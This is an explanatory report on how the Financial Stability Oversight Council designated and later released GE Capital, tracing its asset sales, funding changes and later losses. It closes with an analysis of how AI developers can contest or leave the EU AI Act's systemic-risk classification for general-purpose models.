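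When the designation ended, U.S. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew and Better Markets also presented the decision as a sign that the system was working. Both had reasons to say so, since Lew chaired the Council and Better Markets campaigns for strict financial rules. Their statements are good evidence that a company could have its designation removed, but they do not show that designation caused GE Capital to change.

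Levine and Macey go further and offer a mechanism. They argue that the cost of complying with Dodd-Frank works like a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others. A factory that faces a pollution tax can keep polluting and pay it, or pay less by cutting pollution in whatever way is cheapest. They argue that compliance costs similarly make some businesses more expensive to own, and companies respond by selling the risky ones.

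They call GE Capital the "paradigmatic example". In their account, regulators could choose between four levels of burden: designation alone, the first stage of rules, the second stage, or no designation. GE could reduce its burden by becoming less dangerous, and it could decide which businesses to sell, whereas a regulator that ordered GE to sell would have had to make that choice itself.

The comparison with a tax is useful but imperfect. A polluter that cuts its pollution by 10% pays about 10% less tax. GE Capital got no similar reward for each billion dollars of commercial paper it repaid, because it would remain designated until the Council decided it had done enough. Designation was more like a fixed fee that the company could stop paying only after changing a great deal. Such a fee can encourage a company to make one big change, as GE did, but gives it little reason to make small ones.

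GE Capital had already disposed of more than $100 billion of assets by the end of 2012, before the Council designated it in 2013, so the question is whether designation made it sell faster. Levine and Macey also begin their account in 2013, and say GE Capital started to shed assets soon after designation.

### The timing

If designation caused GE to shrink GE Capital, the pace of shrinking should have changed at some point after July 2013. The simplest test is to look at GE Capital's total assets.

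| Period | Assets at start ($ billion) | Assets at end ($ billion) | Average fall per year ($ billion) | Average fall per year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2008 to end of 2012 | 661 | 549 | 28 | 4.5 |
| End of 2012 to end of 2014 | 549 | 501 | 24 | 4.5 |
| End of 2014 to March 2016 | 501 | 265 | 189 | 40 |

GE Capital shrank at the same yearly pace in the first two periods. After the end of 2014 it shrank about eight times as fast in dollars.

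Sherin gave the Federal Reserve the totals for 2008 and 2014, while the Council published those for 2012 and 2016. Sherin's own figure for 2012 was $539 billion, $10 billion lower than the Council's, and neither explained the difference. With his figure, GE Capital's annual decline slowed a little, from $30 billion before the end of 2012 to $19 billion over the next two years. With either figure, there is no sign of faster selling in the first 18 months of designation. Those two years include six months before the vote, but that is too short a time to hide a large change afterwards.

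Some of the later fall in assets would have happened without the Exit Plan. GE had already arranged disposals that would remove about $94 billion of assets, mostly by separating Synchrony. Subtracting all of that from the $236 billion fall between the end of 2014 and March 2016 leaves $142 billion, or about $114 billion a year, which is still almost five times the pace of the previous two years.

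GE changed course when it adopted the Exit Plan, 21 months after designation. This delay weakens the idea that designation itself drove the sales. But the plan came only four months after the Federal Reserve published its proposed rules, which fits the explanation that GE was responding to the coming requirements. Designation had brought GE Capital few new obligations until then, but the proposal listed requirements with dates, and the company would soon have to start spending money to meet them. Under the proposal, its first capital plan was due in April 2016, and GE would have needed to decide in early 2015 whether to build the systems for it.

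GE Capital's public position changed quickly. Its letter of 2 February 2015 still asked for changes that would help it comply with the rules, and its planned disposals at that time would have left it with roughly $400 billion of assets. GE's board approved the Exit Plan on 2 April. GE must have been studying a sale before the board's approval, and the Harvard case describes the analyses as secret, so the letter may not have reflected the company's thinking at the time.

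The Federal Reserve's rules, the strong market and Synchrony's success all came within about a year, so the timing doesn't show whether the rules led GE to shrink GE Capital. A forward-looking company might also have reacted to the expected cost of designation as soon as the Council voted. If so, the slow pace of 2013 and 2014 would count against designation as a cause, unless GE expected milder rules than it got.

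The kind of change GE made is better evidence of designation's effect than the amount it sold. A company leaving finance because of poor returns would sell its weakest businesses at good prices. It would have less reason to promise regulators a commercial paper balance of $5 billion, reorganise its foreign and American units under separate holding companies, or replace dozens of banks' credit lines with one from its parent. GE did all three, and it designed the reorganisation partly to get the designation removed. Some of the changes also had ordinary business reasons. For example, GE Capital had little need to keep issuing commercial paper when sales were bringing in so much cash.

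GE would probably have kept shrinking GE Capital without the designation, and might eventually have sold much of it. Once the Federal Reserve had turned the designation into specific rules, GE had a reason to sell sooner, sell more and change its funding in ways the Council would accept. There isn't enough evidence to say what share of the sales the designation caused.

### Unclear exit, high cost

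Some critics thought the Council should not get credit even if designation did push GE to sell, because it had not told companies how to get the designation removed. After GE Capital's release, American Action Forum's paper *Hotel California* said there was still no clear process for designating or releasing a company. GE Capital was released only after GE had sold more than $270 billion of assets.

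The Bipartisan Policy Center complained after the Council kept GE Capital's designation in 2014 without giving reasons. The Center asked whether reviews would follow general principles or treat each company separately, whether the staff who had built the case for designation would also review it, and what part the Federal Reserve would play.

Staff who have argued that a company is dangerous may be slow to accept that it has become safe. But they know the company's risks better than anyone else at the Council, and a new team would depend more on what the company told it.

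Schwarcz and Zaring answer the critics by describing designation as "regulation by threat". The Council designates a few companies, and the burden this puts on them deters others from taking similar risks. The Council does not need to draw an exact line between safe and dangerous companies, because an uncertain line encourages companies to stay well away from it. If the Council published a precise rule, companies could take on as much risk as the rule allowed and look for ways around it. Schwarcz and Zaring accept that the uncertainty is a real burden for companies near the line but consider it less important than preventing another Lehman Brothers.

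Their answer is stronger for companies that have not yet been designated, which can avoid designation cheaply by not building up risk. A designated company has to spend money to change, and it will spend less if it doubts that the Council will remove the designation in return. GE reduced this doubt by meeting the Council's staff for more than a year before it applied, but a company with worse relations might not have learned as clearly what would work.

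GE Capital is also only indirect evidence that the threat of designation deterred other companies. Schwarcz and Zaring use it to show that designation was burdensome enough to make a company change to escape it. This supports their view that other companies would want to avoid designation, but it does not show how many were deterred.

### The threat today

The Council has probably had no nonbank company under designation for most of the past decade. It designated three companies besides GE Capital, all insurers. MetLife won its release in court in 2016, and the Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. It appears not to have designated any company since.

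An empty list of designated firms is not necessarily a failure. Schwarcz and Zaring expected a good regulator to use the power rarely, because the threat of designation should usually be enough. Their example is from 2012, when the SEC was slow to reform money market funds. The Treasury Secretary urged the Council to consider using its designation powers if the SEC did not act, which would have brought the Federal Reserve into an area the SEC regulated. The SEC adopted major reforms in 2014. Schwarcz and Zaring believe it would probably have refused without the threat, though it had also faced years of pressure over the funds' role in the 2008 crisis.

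A threat like this depends on people believing the Council would carry it out. The Council's 2026 proposal would make it less likely to do so by requiring it to weigh costs against benefits before designating a company. Schwarcz and Zaring oppose such a requirement because it would limit the discretion that makes the threat effective. NYU Stern's *Lowering the Bar on Financial Regulation is Fraught with Risk*, written about an earlier retreat from designation, warned that the Council would remove "an important deterrent to excessive risk-taking". Supporters of the requirement could reply that a costly power needs a check on its use, particularly when a court has already overturned one designation.

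GE Capital's history suggests another weakness, that designation takes effect slowly. The Federal Reserve took two years to write its rules, and the full set would not have applied until four and a half years after the designation. A company that built up dangerous short-term funding today might reasonably expect several profitable years before designation cost it much, even if the Council decided to act.

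### When designation worked as an incentive

GE responded to designation because staying designated had a real cost and GE could avoid most of it, conditions that do not always hold. Designation was mainly a label at first, and the pace of sales changed only after the Federal Reserve had put specific duties in writing. The two-stage order came too late to explain GE's decision to sell, but it gave GE a reason to finish quickly, because the most demanding rules would never apply if GE shed its designation by January 2018.

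GE also knew that the Council's main objection was to GE Capital's short-term funding, and this objection was specific enough for GE to work out which debts to repay first. If the Council had said only that GE Capital was too big or too complex, GE would have had to guess how much to sell and might have made changes that did little to reduce the danger.

GE could give up the source of the danger because GE Capital could repay its commercial paper within months, buyers were willing to pay for its loans, and GE had a large industrial business to fall back on. The Week's *The demise of GE Capital*, written soon after the plan, pointed out that most other designated companies did little except finance and so had no such way out. It concluded that regulators should make designation more unpleasant. That might push more companies to change, but a company that cannot drop its main business might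 instead fight the designation or pay the cost.

Sarah Wyeth, an analyst at Standard & Poor's, told Euromoney that no other US company had GE's mix of business and risk. Carmakers such as Ford and General Motors also own lenders, but these mostly finance purchases of the carmakers' own vehicles, so selling the lenders could hurt car sales. GE Capital lent mainly to borrowers who were not GE customers, so GE could sell most of it and keep making jet engines.

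Finally, regulators could check whether GE had changed. Companies report how much commercial paper they have outstanding, and examiners can verify the figure. The Federal Reserve already had examiners at GE Capital. If the Council had needed to rely on GE's word that it was now safer, it would have had much less reason to remove the designation, and GE would have had less reason to make the changes.

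## What became of the sold businesses and of GE

GE had disposed of about $272 billion of GE Capital's assets by March 2016. Most of those loans and leases continued under new owners, who took on the risk of default. The funding changed more, because most of the new owners relied less on money that investors could withdraw in a panic. In January 2018, GE took a $9.5 billion charge on the insurance business it had kept. Its power business was also in trouble at the time, and GE later split into three companies.

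If a haulage firm goes bankrupt owing $100,000 on a truck, whoever owns the loan takes the loss. Selling the loan does not make bankruptcy less likely, but it can change what happens when lenders panic. An owner that funded the loan with 30-day commercial paper has to find $100,000 within a month, perhaps by selling the loan cheaply, while an owner that funded it with insured deposits or a ten-year bond can wait for the firm to repay.

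### Businesses that ended up in banks

Banks, or groups that own a bank, ended up with at least $155 billion of the assets, about 57% of the total. That figure covers Synchrony, the foreign banks, and the businesses that Wells Fargo, Capital One and Bank of Montreal bought. It is rough because GE valued the assets on different dates, and it leaves out Wells Fargo's share of the property loans.

Synchrony is still an independent company and a large issuer of store cards. It owns a savings bank, so the Federal Reserve supervises the whole group, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises the bank. Deposits now provide most of its funding, and the FDIC insures most of them. Card debt is unsecured, so Synchrony could still lose a lot of money in a recession. But a loss of confidence would probably drain its funding much more slowly than it would have drained GE Capital's commercial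 paper.

Wells Fargo, the biggest buyer of the commercial lending units, funded itself mainly with deposits and was already on the international list of the most systemically important banks. The $37 billion or more that it bought equaled only about 2% of its assets at the time. The loans therefore moved from a company that the Council had only recently brought under bank-like supervision to a bank that the Federal Reserve had long supervised.

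Moving loans into banks passes some of the remaining risk to the deposit insurance fund, which all insured banks pay for. The sales also made one of the largest US banks slightly larger.

### The property loans

Blackstone's funds bought most of the property business. Investors in such funds usually commit their money for years, so they cannot start a run. But property funds also borrow, often from banks, and a fall in property prices would hurt those lenders too.

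No banking regulator decides how much capital such a fund must hold. The SEC regulates Blackstone as an investment adviser, mainly to protect the people who invest with it. Supervision of these assets therefore became lighter when they left GE Capital, though their funding probably became more stable. Commercial property loans usually last five to ten years, so borrowers have probably repaid or refinanced many of the loans that GE sold in 2015.

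### Antares, the private-equity lender

Antares Capital, which lends to mid-sized companies owned by private equity firms, is the clearest example of risk that left GE Capital without entering a bank. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, now CPP Investments, bought it in 2015. No banking regulator supervises Antares as a group.

Antares has grown a great deal since then. At the end of 2023 it had $29.0 billion of assets and managed or administered $69.0 billion of capital, including other investors' money, according to a Morningstar DBRS rating report (2024). By the end of 2025 it managed or administered about $90 billion, according to Antares Capital. According to the research paper *Private Credit Markets* (2026), such lenders can monitor a borrower as closely as a bank does, and they lend to companies with more debt than bank regulators tolerate. So some of this lending has grown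 outside banks partly because the rules there are looser.

Antares funds itself very differently from GE Capital. At the end of 2023 it owed $19.9 billion. About $9.0 billion of this was in collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are securitisations of company loans, and these notes fall due between 2031 and 2037. Antares owed banks about $8.8 billion, and the remaining $2.2 billion was unsecured.

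| | GE Capital, end of 2012 | Antares, end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $29 billion |
| Owners' equity as a share of assets | 15% | 25% |
| Debt due soon | About 36% within one year | About 3% within two years |
| Support from the owner | Indirect agreement with GE | Expected, but not promised |

The two equity figures are not quite comparable because the Antares figure excludes intangible assets such as goodwill. Excluding goodwill from GE Capital's figure would lower it and widen the gap.

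Banks are still exposed to this business because they have lent Antares $8.8 billion. Antares's loans secure that debt, and its owners would lose their roughly $7 billion of equity before the banks lost anything. CPP Investments owns about 83% of Antares, and Morningstar DBRS rates Antares one step higher than it otherwise would because it expects CPP Investments to help in a crisis. CPP Investments (2026) reported that the pension fund it manages had C$780.7 billion at the end of 2025, so it could afford to help, but it has no obligation like the one GE took on for GE Capital.

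Antares now also raises money from other investors. Davis Polk's *Antares Capital closes $8.5 billion Senior Loan Fund III* lists insurers, asset managers and family offices among the investors in one of its funds. *Private Credit Markets* cites a 2024 warning from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) about insurers in this market. Insurers' obligations run for decades, while private credit funds usually invest for five to seven years, so an insurer whose loans have been repaid has to find new investments, perhaps at lower returns. GE Capital had the reverse problem in 2008, when it had to find new lenders or run out of cash.

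Antares opened a fund to private investors in 2025, which brings it a little closer to the old danger of a run. AltsWire's *Antares BDC Ends First Full Year With NAV 1.7% Below Launch Price* (2026) reports that the fund had borrowed $968.1 million, or 1.22 times its investors' equity, by 31 March 2026. The Antares Private Credit Fund's *4Q 2025 Quarterly Update* (2026) acknowledges that withdrawals from some other private credit funds attracted attention early in the year. Funds of this type usually limit how much investors can take out each quarter, which slows a run but may itself worry investors who want to leave.

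### Borrowers after GE Capital left

The Council feared in 2013 that borrowers would suffer if GE Capital stopped lending. A planned exit is much less disruptive than a collapse, but it could still have left some customers with less credit or higher interest rates. No published study seems to follow GE Capital's borrowers, so the best evidence comes from other lenders that pulled back.

The four largest US banks cut their small-business lending sharply in 2008. *The Decline of Big-Bank Lending to Small Business* (Chen, Hanson and Stein, 2017) compares counties where those banks had a large market share with counties where they did not. Where the share was large, credit fell, interest rates rose and fewer businesses expanded. Other lenders slowly filled the gap after 2010, but interest rates stayed higher and wages stayed lower.

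Gopal and Schnabl (2021) found that finance companies and online lenders replaced much of the bank lending that small firms lost after 2008. This is mildly reassuring because it shows that one type of lender can replace another, but the replacements included finance companies, and GE Capital was a very large finance company. In related work, Gopal notes that such lenders make nearly half of all US small-business loans and that economists often ignore them, which may be why nobody has studied GE's exit closely.

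GE Capital's sales probably did less harm than the four banks' cutbacks, which came in a crisis, when few others wanted to lend. GE sold working businesses in a strong market to buyers who wanted to keep the customers. Two weeks after GE announced the Exit Plan, Inside Mortgage Finance's *GE Capital's Wind Down Could Hurt ABS Market* (2015) reported a different concern, at Barclays and elsewhere, that the market for securitised loans could lose an important issuer.

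### The insurance business that GE kept

The old insurance business that GE was winding down had $36 billion of assets in early 2016. Its largest problem was long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes, assisted living or home care. Other insurers had sold the policies, and GE's business had reinsured them, agreeing to cover claims in return for part of the premiums.

Other insurers also misjudged these policies. By the mid-2000s, many had decided that they had badly underestimated how many people would claim and how long they would need care, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *The Bad Bet That Insurers Can't Shake* (2018). Insurers cannot easily escape such a mistake because they have promised to pay claims for as long as the policyholders live.

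In 2017, GE began a full review of its reserves, the money set aside for future claims. That November its finance chief, Jamie Miller, told investors to expect a charge of more than $3 billion, according to IndustryWeek's *GE Charged $6.2 Billion after Insurance Burn* (2018). On 16 January 2018, GE (2018) announced a charge of $9.5 billion before tax, or $6.2 billion after tax. Its chief executive, John Flannery, called this "deeply disappointing".

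GE also gave an after-tax figure of $7.5 billion, because US tax rates had just changed. A company can deduct a loss from its taxable profit, so at the old rate of 35%, a $9.5 billion loss saved about $3.3 billion of tax and left a cost of $6.2 billion. At the new rate of 21%, it saved only $2.0 billion and left a cost of $7.5 billion.

GE Capital also had to put cash into the insurance business. GE expected the payments to total about $15 billion over seven years, with $3 billion in early 2018 and about $2 billion a year from 2019 to 2024. The total was larger than the accounting charge because insurance regulators require companies to allow for worse outcomes than ordinary accounting does. The total also equaled more than 40% of the assets the insurance business had in 2016.

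The loss was large, but GE Capital could cover it over time. Policyholders claim when they need care, so they cannot all demand their money in one week as buyers of commercial paper can. The Kansas Insurance Department, the business's main regulator, also let GE Capital spread out the $15 billion in payments, which would have been much harder to make all at once.

In 2016 the Council had noted that GE Capital could not use most of the insurer's bonds to pay other debts, but it did not discuss in its published explanation whether the reserves were large enough. Regulators could still require GE Capital to put money into the insurer, and GE Capital did put money in.

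### Trouble at GE

GE had promised to pay GE Capital's debts, and its ability to do so now depended mainly on its industrial businesses. The Los Angeles Times' *GE casting off lending business in return to its industrial roots* (2015) gave the huge 9HA gas turbine as an example of what GE would make. GE's power business, which made those turbines, turned out to be one of its weakest.

GE settled charges with the SEC in December 2020 and paid a $200 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020), GE did not explain to investors that a quarter of GE Power's profits in 2016, and nearly half in the first three quarters of 2017, came from lowering earlier estimates of its costs.

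GE Capital was involved in GE Power's problems because it bought customers' unpaid bills from the business. GE had told investors that its industrial businesses were collecting more cash, but much of the increase came from these sales, which brought GE Power money sooner and left it less to collect later.

The SEC also found that from 2015 to 2017 GE lowered its projected costs for long-term care claims while claims were becoming more expensive, and did not tell investors how uncertain the estimates were. Those years include the Council's review. ThinkAdvisor's *GE Puts SEC Long-Term Care Insurance Probe Behind It* (2020) describes an allegation that GE knowingly assumed too much improvement in policyholders' health. GE pointed out that the SEC had not alleged any misstatement in its past accounts or required it to correct them.

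GE's share price fell almost 75% over 2017 and 2018 as these problems came to light. In November 2017, GE halved its annual dividend from 96 to 48 cents a share, according to Reuters' *GE to take US$6.2 billion charge in finance arm in Q4*. GE Capital also stopped paying dividends to GE, which had relied heavily on them in early 2016. GE therefore lost an important source of money just as its power profits were weakening.

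In October 2018 the rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's each cut GE's credit rating by two steps, leaving it three steps above "junk". Its short-term rating fell too, which pushed GE out of the main commercial paper market and into a smaller, more expensive one where money market funds buy little. GE could still borrow and kept paying its debts.

GE Capital's losses weakened the parent that had guaranteed its debt. The extent is harder to judge, because GE's power business was failing at the same time and the SEC linked the fall in the share price to both. GE said that GE Capital had enough cash to pay for the insurance shortfall itself and that GE's industrial businesses would not be affected.

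### Aircraft leasing and the break-up

Aircraft leasing was the biggest business GE Capital still had, and the Council had named it as a remaining risk. GE sold it in 2021 to AerCap, a lessor based in Ireland, for about $30 billion in cash, shares and notes. AerCap funded much of the price by selling long-term bonds, and GE used the cash to reduce its debts. The combined fleet made AerCap by far the largest aircraft lessor in the world, so airlines came to depend more on one company.

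GE then split into three companies. GE HealthCare became a separate company in 2023 and GE Vernova, the energy business, in 2024. The remaining company, which makes jet engines, took the name GE Aerospace. It is the same legal company that took over GE Capital's bonds in December 2015, so it still owes the bonds due in 2035. It also kept the old insurance business.

### How the 2016 decision looks now

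The Council had claimed that distress at GE Capital would no longer threaten US financial stability, not that GE Capital was sound. GE Capital had gone further in its own request, calling itself "substantially more resilient to financial distress". The $9.5 billion pre-tax insurance charge, equal to a quarter of GE Capital's equity in March 2016, weakens the company's claim more than the Council's.

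On a favourable reading, the Council was right to remove the designation. GE Capital suffered a very large loss, and its parent lost most of its market value and had its credit rating cut by two steps. Yet no money market fund broke the buck because of GE Capital, and the government did not have to guarantee its debt as it had in 2008. Shareholders bore most of the losses, and the damage did not spread to the wider economy, which was the Council's concern.

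A critic would say that the Financial Stability Oversight Council was lucky. It had written that GE's guarantee would help unless GE and GE Capital were in distress at the same time, and less than two years later both were in trouble. The Council had also reasoned that GE Capital's debts could spread harm only if investors began to doubt that GE could pay, and by October 2018 the rating agencies were somewhat more doubtful that it could. But the economy was growing, and GE had time to sell businesses and reduce its borrowing, which it might not have had in a year like 2008.

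Keeping GE Capital's designation might not have stopped its dividends to GE or revealed its insurance problem. A critic could argue that the Council released GE Capital too early, because it planned to pay GE $18 billion of dividends in 2016, more than the $15 billion it later needed for insurance. But its first capital plan was not due until 2018, and its stress tests were due a year after that. The tests might have missed the insurance problem too, since they model a recession, while long-term care costs depend mostly on how long people live and how ill they become. Federal Reserve examiners were still at GE Capital in 2015 and early 2016, when GE was already lowering its estimates, and the problem did not become public until 2017.

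The events of 2018 are only a weak test of the Council's decision, because GE Capital never came close to default. March 2020 was a harder test of the change in GE Capital's funding. As the pandemic spread, investors again pulled money out of prime money market funds, and the Federal Reserve reopened the programme through which it had bought GE's commercial paper in 2008. At the time, GE Capital's biggest business was leasing aircraft to airlines, which had almost stopped flying. If it had still needed to roll over $43 billion of commercial paper, it would have had to find buyers under those conditions.

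## How an AI developer can leave a systemic-risk classification

The Council reviewed GE Capital every year and removed its designation once the company's failure would have done less damage to others. A developer has fewer ways to get an AI model out of the EU AI Act's systemic-risk class. The Act classifies individual models, not companies, usually because of the amount of computation used in training, which can't be reduced afterward. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but only when it first notifies the regulator, and it can't cite safeguards as a reason.

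### How the EU classifies a model

The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its provider. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must also document how the model works.

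Article 55 gives extra duties to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces them through its AI Office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes four:

- testing the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assessing and reducing systemic risks at EU level
- reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse

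The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Under Article 51, a model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

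The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rule of thumb for large language models of a common design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the 10^25 threshold. Under the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, this training would take about 70 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and would cross the threshold after about 23.

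The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it must consider the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, measured capabilities (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), reach among businesses, and number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

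A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. Providers plan their computing well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

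### Arguing that a model is an exception

When a provider notifies the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets it argue that the model does not present systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". The Commission's guidelines explain which arguments it will accept. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

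A provider's best argument is that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The provider might show that the model scores well below the leading models on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, or forecast its scores if training has not finished. The European Commission also advises providers to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools. The provider has to prove its case with evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

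The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one trained with 3 × 10^25. The standard for "most advanced" rises as newer models overtake older ones, but the Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

The Commission will not accept the argument that a highly capable model is safe because its provider has added safeguards or plans to add them. It reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. For example, if a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a filter that blocks such requests helps the provider meet its duties under Article 55 but does not remove them.

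The Commission's rule makes sense because, if safeguards ended the classification, the provider would no longer have a duty to maintain them, and a thief who copied the model could run it without the filter. The Council took a similar approach when it assumed that GE Capital was already in distress. But it did give GE Capital credit for its parent's guarantee, which also protected against a danger that remained. The drawback of the rule is that it puts providers with excellent safeguards in the same class as those with poor ones.

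In theory, a provider could still argue that its model, though among the most capable, is harmless for some reason other than safeguards. The Commission gives no example of such a model, and it is hard to think of one.

If the Commission plans to reject a provider's arguments, it must first let the provider see a draft of the decision and respond. The provider's duties continue while it waits for the decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that ignored them in the meantime would already be in breach. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it notifies the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

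### Asking for a reassessment

Article 52 also lets a provider ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if the Commission designated the model using the Annex XIII criteria. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text in force since 27 July 2026, requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong would have to go to court instead.

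The provider must wait at least six months after the designation before asking the Commission to reassess the model. If the Commission reassesses it and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least six months after that decision to ask again. The Commission has to take each request into account, but it can decide not to reassess the model, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. GE Capital, by contrast, did not have to ask for its yearly reviews.

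This route is the Act's closest equivalent to the one GE Capital took. A provider can change how its model measures against some of the Annex XIII criteria after training, for example by serving fewer businesses or removing the model's access to tools. It could then ask the Commission to reassess the classification.

A model that entered the class because of its training compute, which is the usual way in, has no such route. Its provider can argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines describe a way to do so later. The Commission might still consider new evidence from the provider, but Article 52 doesn't require it to.

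### The rules in practice by late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that does not reopen the AI Act itself. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), published by the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cited an internal note and listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission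 had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

If the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even though the model itself had not changed. The Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

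Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to press reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

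Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have done so by late November 2026. No accepted rebuttal or completed reassessment seems to be public either, so a provider that wants to leave the class has no example to follow. GE Capital had no example either, but its regulators' staff discussed its plans with the company for more than a year.

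### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU. The company notifies the Commission but does not persuade it that the model is an exception. It later considers four ways to make the model less dangerous or remove it from the systemic-risk class.

| What the company does | Training compute (FLOP) | Result under the Act |
|---|---|---|
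| Withdraws the model completely | 3.0 × 10^25 | No formal exit, but little left for the duties to cover |
| Trains out a dangerous capability | 3.1 × 10^25 | Still in the class |
| Adds safeguards | 3.0 × 10^25 | Still in the class |
| Withdraws it and offers a new model trained below the line | 0.8 × 10^25 for the new model | New model outside the class unless the Commission designates it |

**Withdrawal.** Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set out a procedure for ending a classification by withdrawing a model. The European Commission considers a model's life to include its development, availability and use, so the company has little left to assess or report once all three have stopped. Closing customer access may not be enough, because the Commission also treats a model used only internally as being on the market if the process it is used in is essential to a service the provider sells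 or affects people's rights in the EU. Withdrawal works even less well if the company has published the model's parameters, because it cannot take back downloaded copies.

**Training out a capability.** Suppose the model could help someone make a virus more infectious, and the company uses another 10^24 FLOP of training to remove that knowledge. The Commission counts any computation that directly updates the model's parameters, so the total rises to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company also can't present the result as a new model, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

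The company would have struggled even if it had removed the knowledge before notifying the Commission, because a model can lack one dangerous skill and still match the most advanced models at almost everything. The Commission might also regard the removal as a safeguard, and safeguards do not count. The company could reply that a missing skill is one of the model's "specific characteristics". The Court of Justice might agree, but no court has decided this yet. The removal would still help the company meet its duty to reduce risk.

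The company's clearest way to leave the class is to train a new model from scratch with less compute and withdraw the old one. The old model would remain in the class if it stayed on sale. The company would have only the ordinary duties for the new model unless the Commission designated that model.

When the Commission adds up a model's training compute, it includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the company discards. Suppose training the new model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company also has the old model write private training data, keeping one answer in ten. If the answers it kept took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to produce, all the answers together took 3 × 10^24. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold.

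But the Commission does not count all the compute that contributed to the new model. If the company used distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the old one, the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the old model would not count towards the new model's total. It would count if the company instead made the new model by cutting down the old one and reusing its parameters.

It is less clear whether the distilled model would count as a new model. The Commission says distillation is one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model. The most likely reading is that a distilled model is new if it had its own large training run, but not if it was made by lightly reworking the old model.

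GE Capital could also shrink by selling businesses, and its designation no longer covered the loans it sold. Selling an AI model would not have the same effect, because the model would presumably stay in the class and the buyer would become its provider once it offered the model under its own name. A company that only modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, which is 10^25 FLOP here. The Commission then presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too.

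### Company revenue in US state laws

Some US states also use compute to decide which developers to regulate, but they consider revenue too. California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar tests, and Illinois's SB 315 also relies on compute and revenue.

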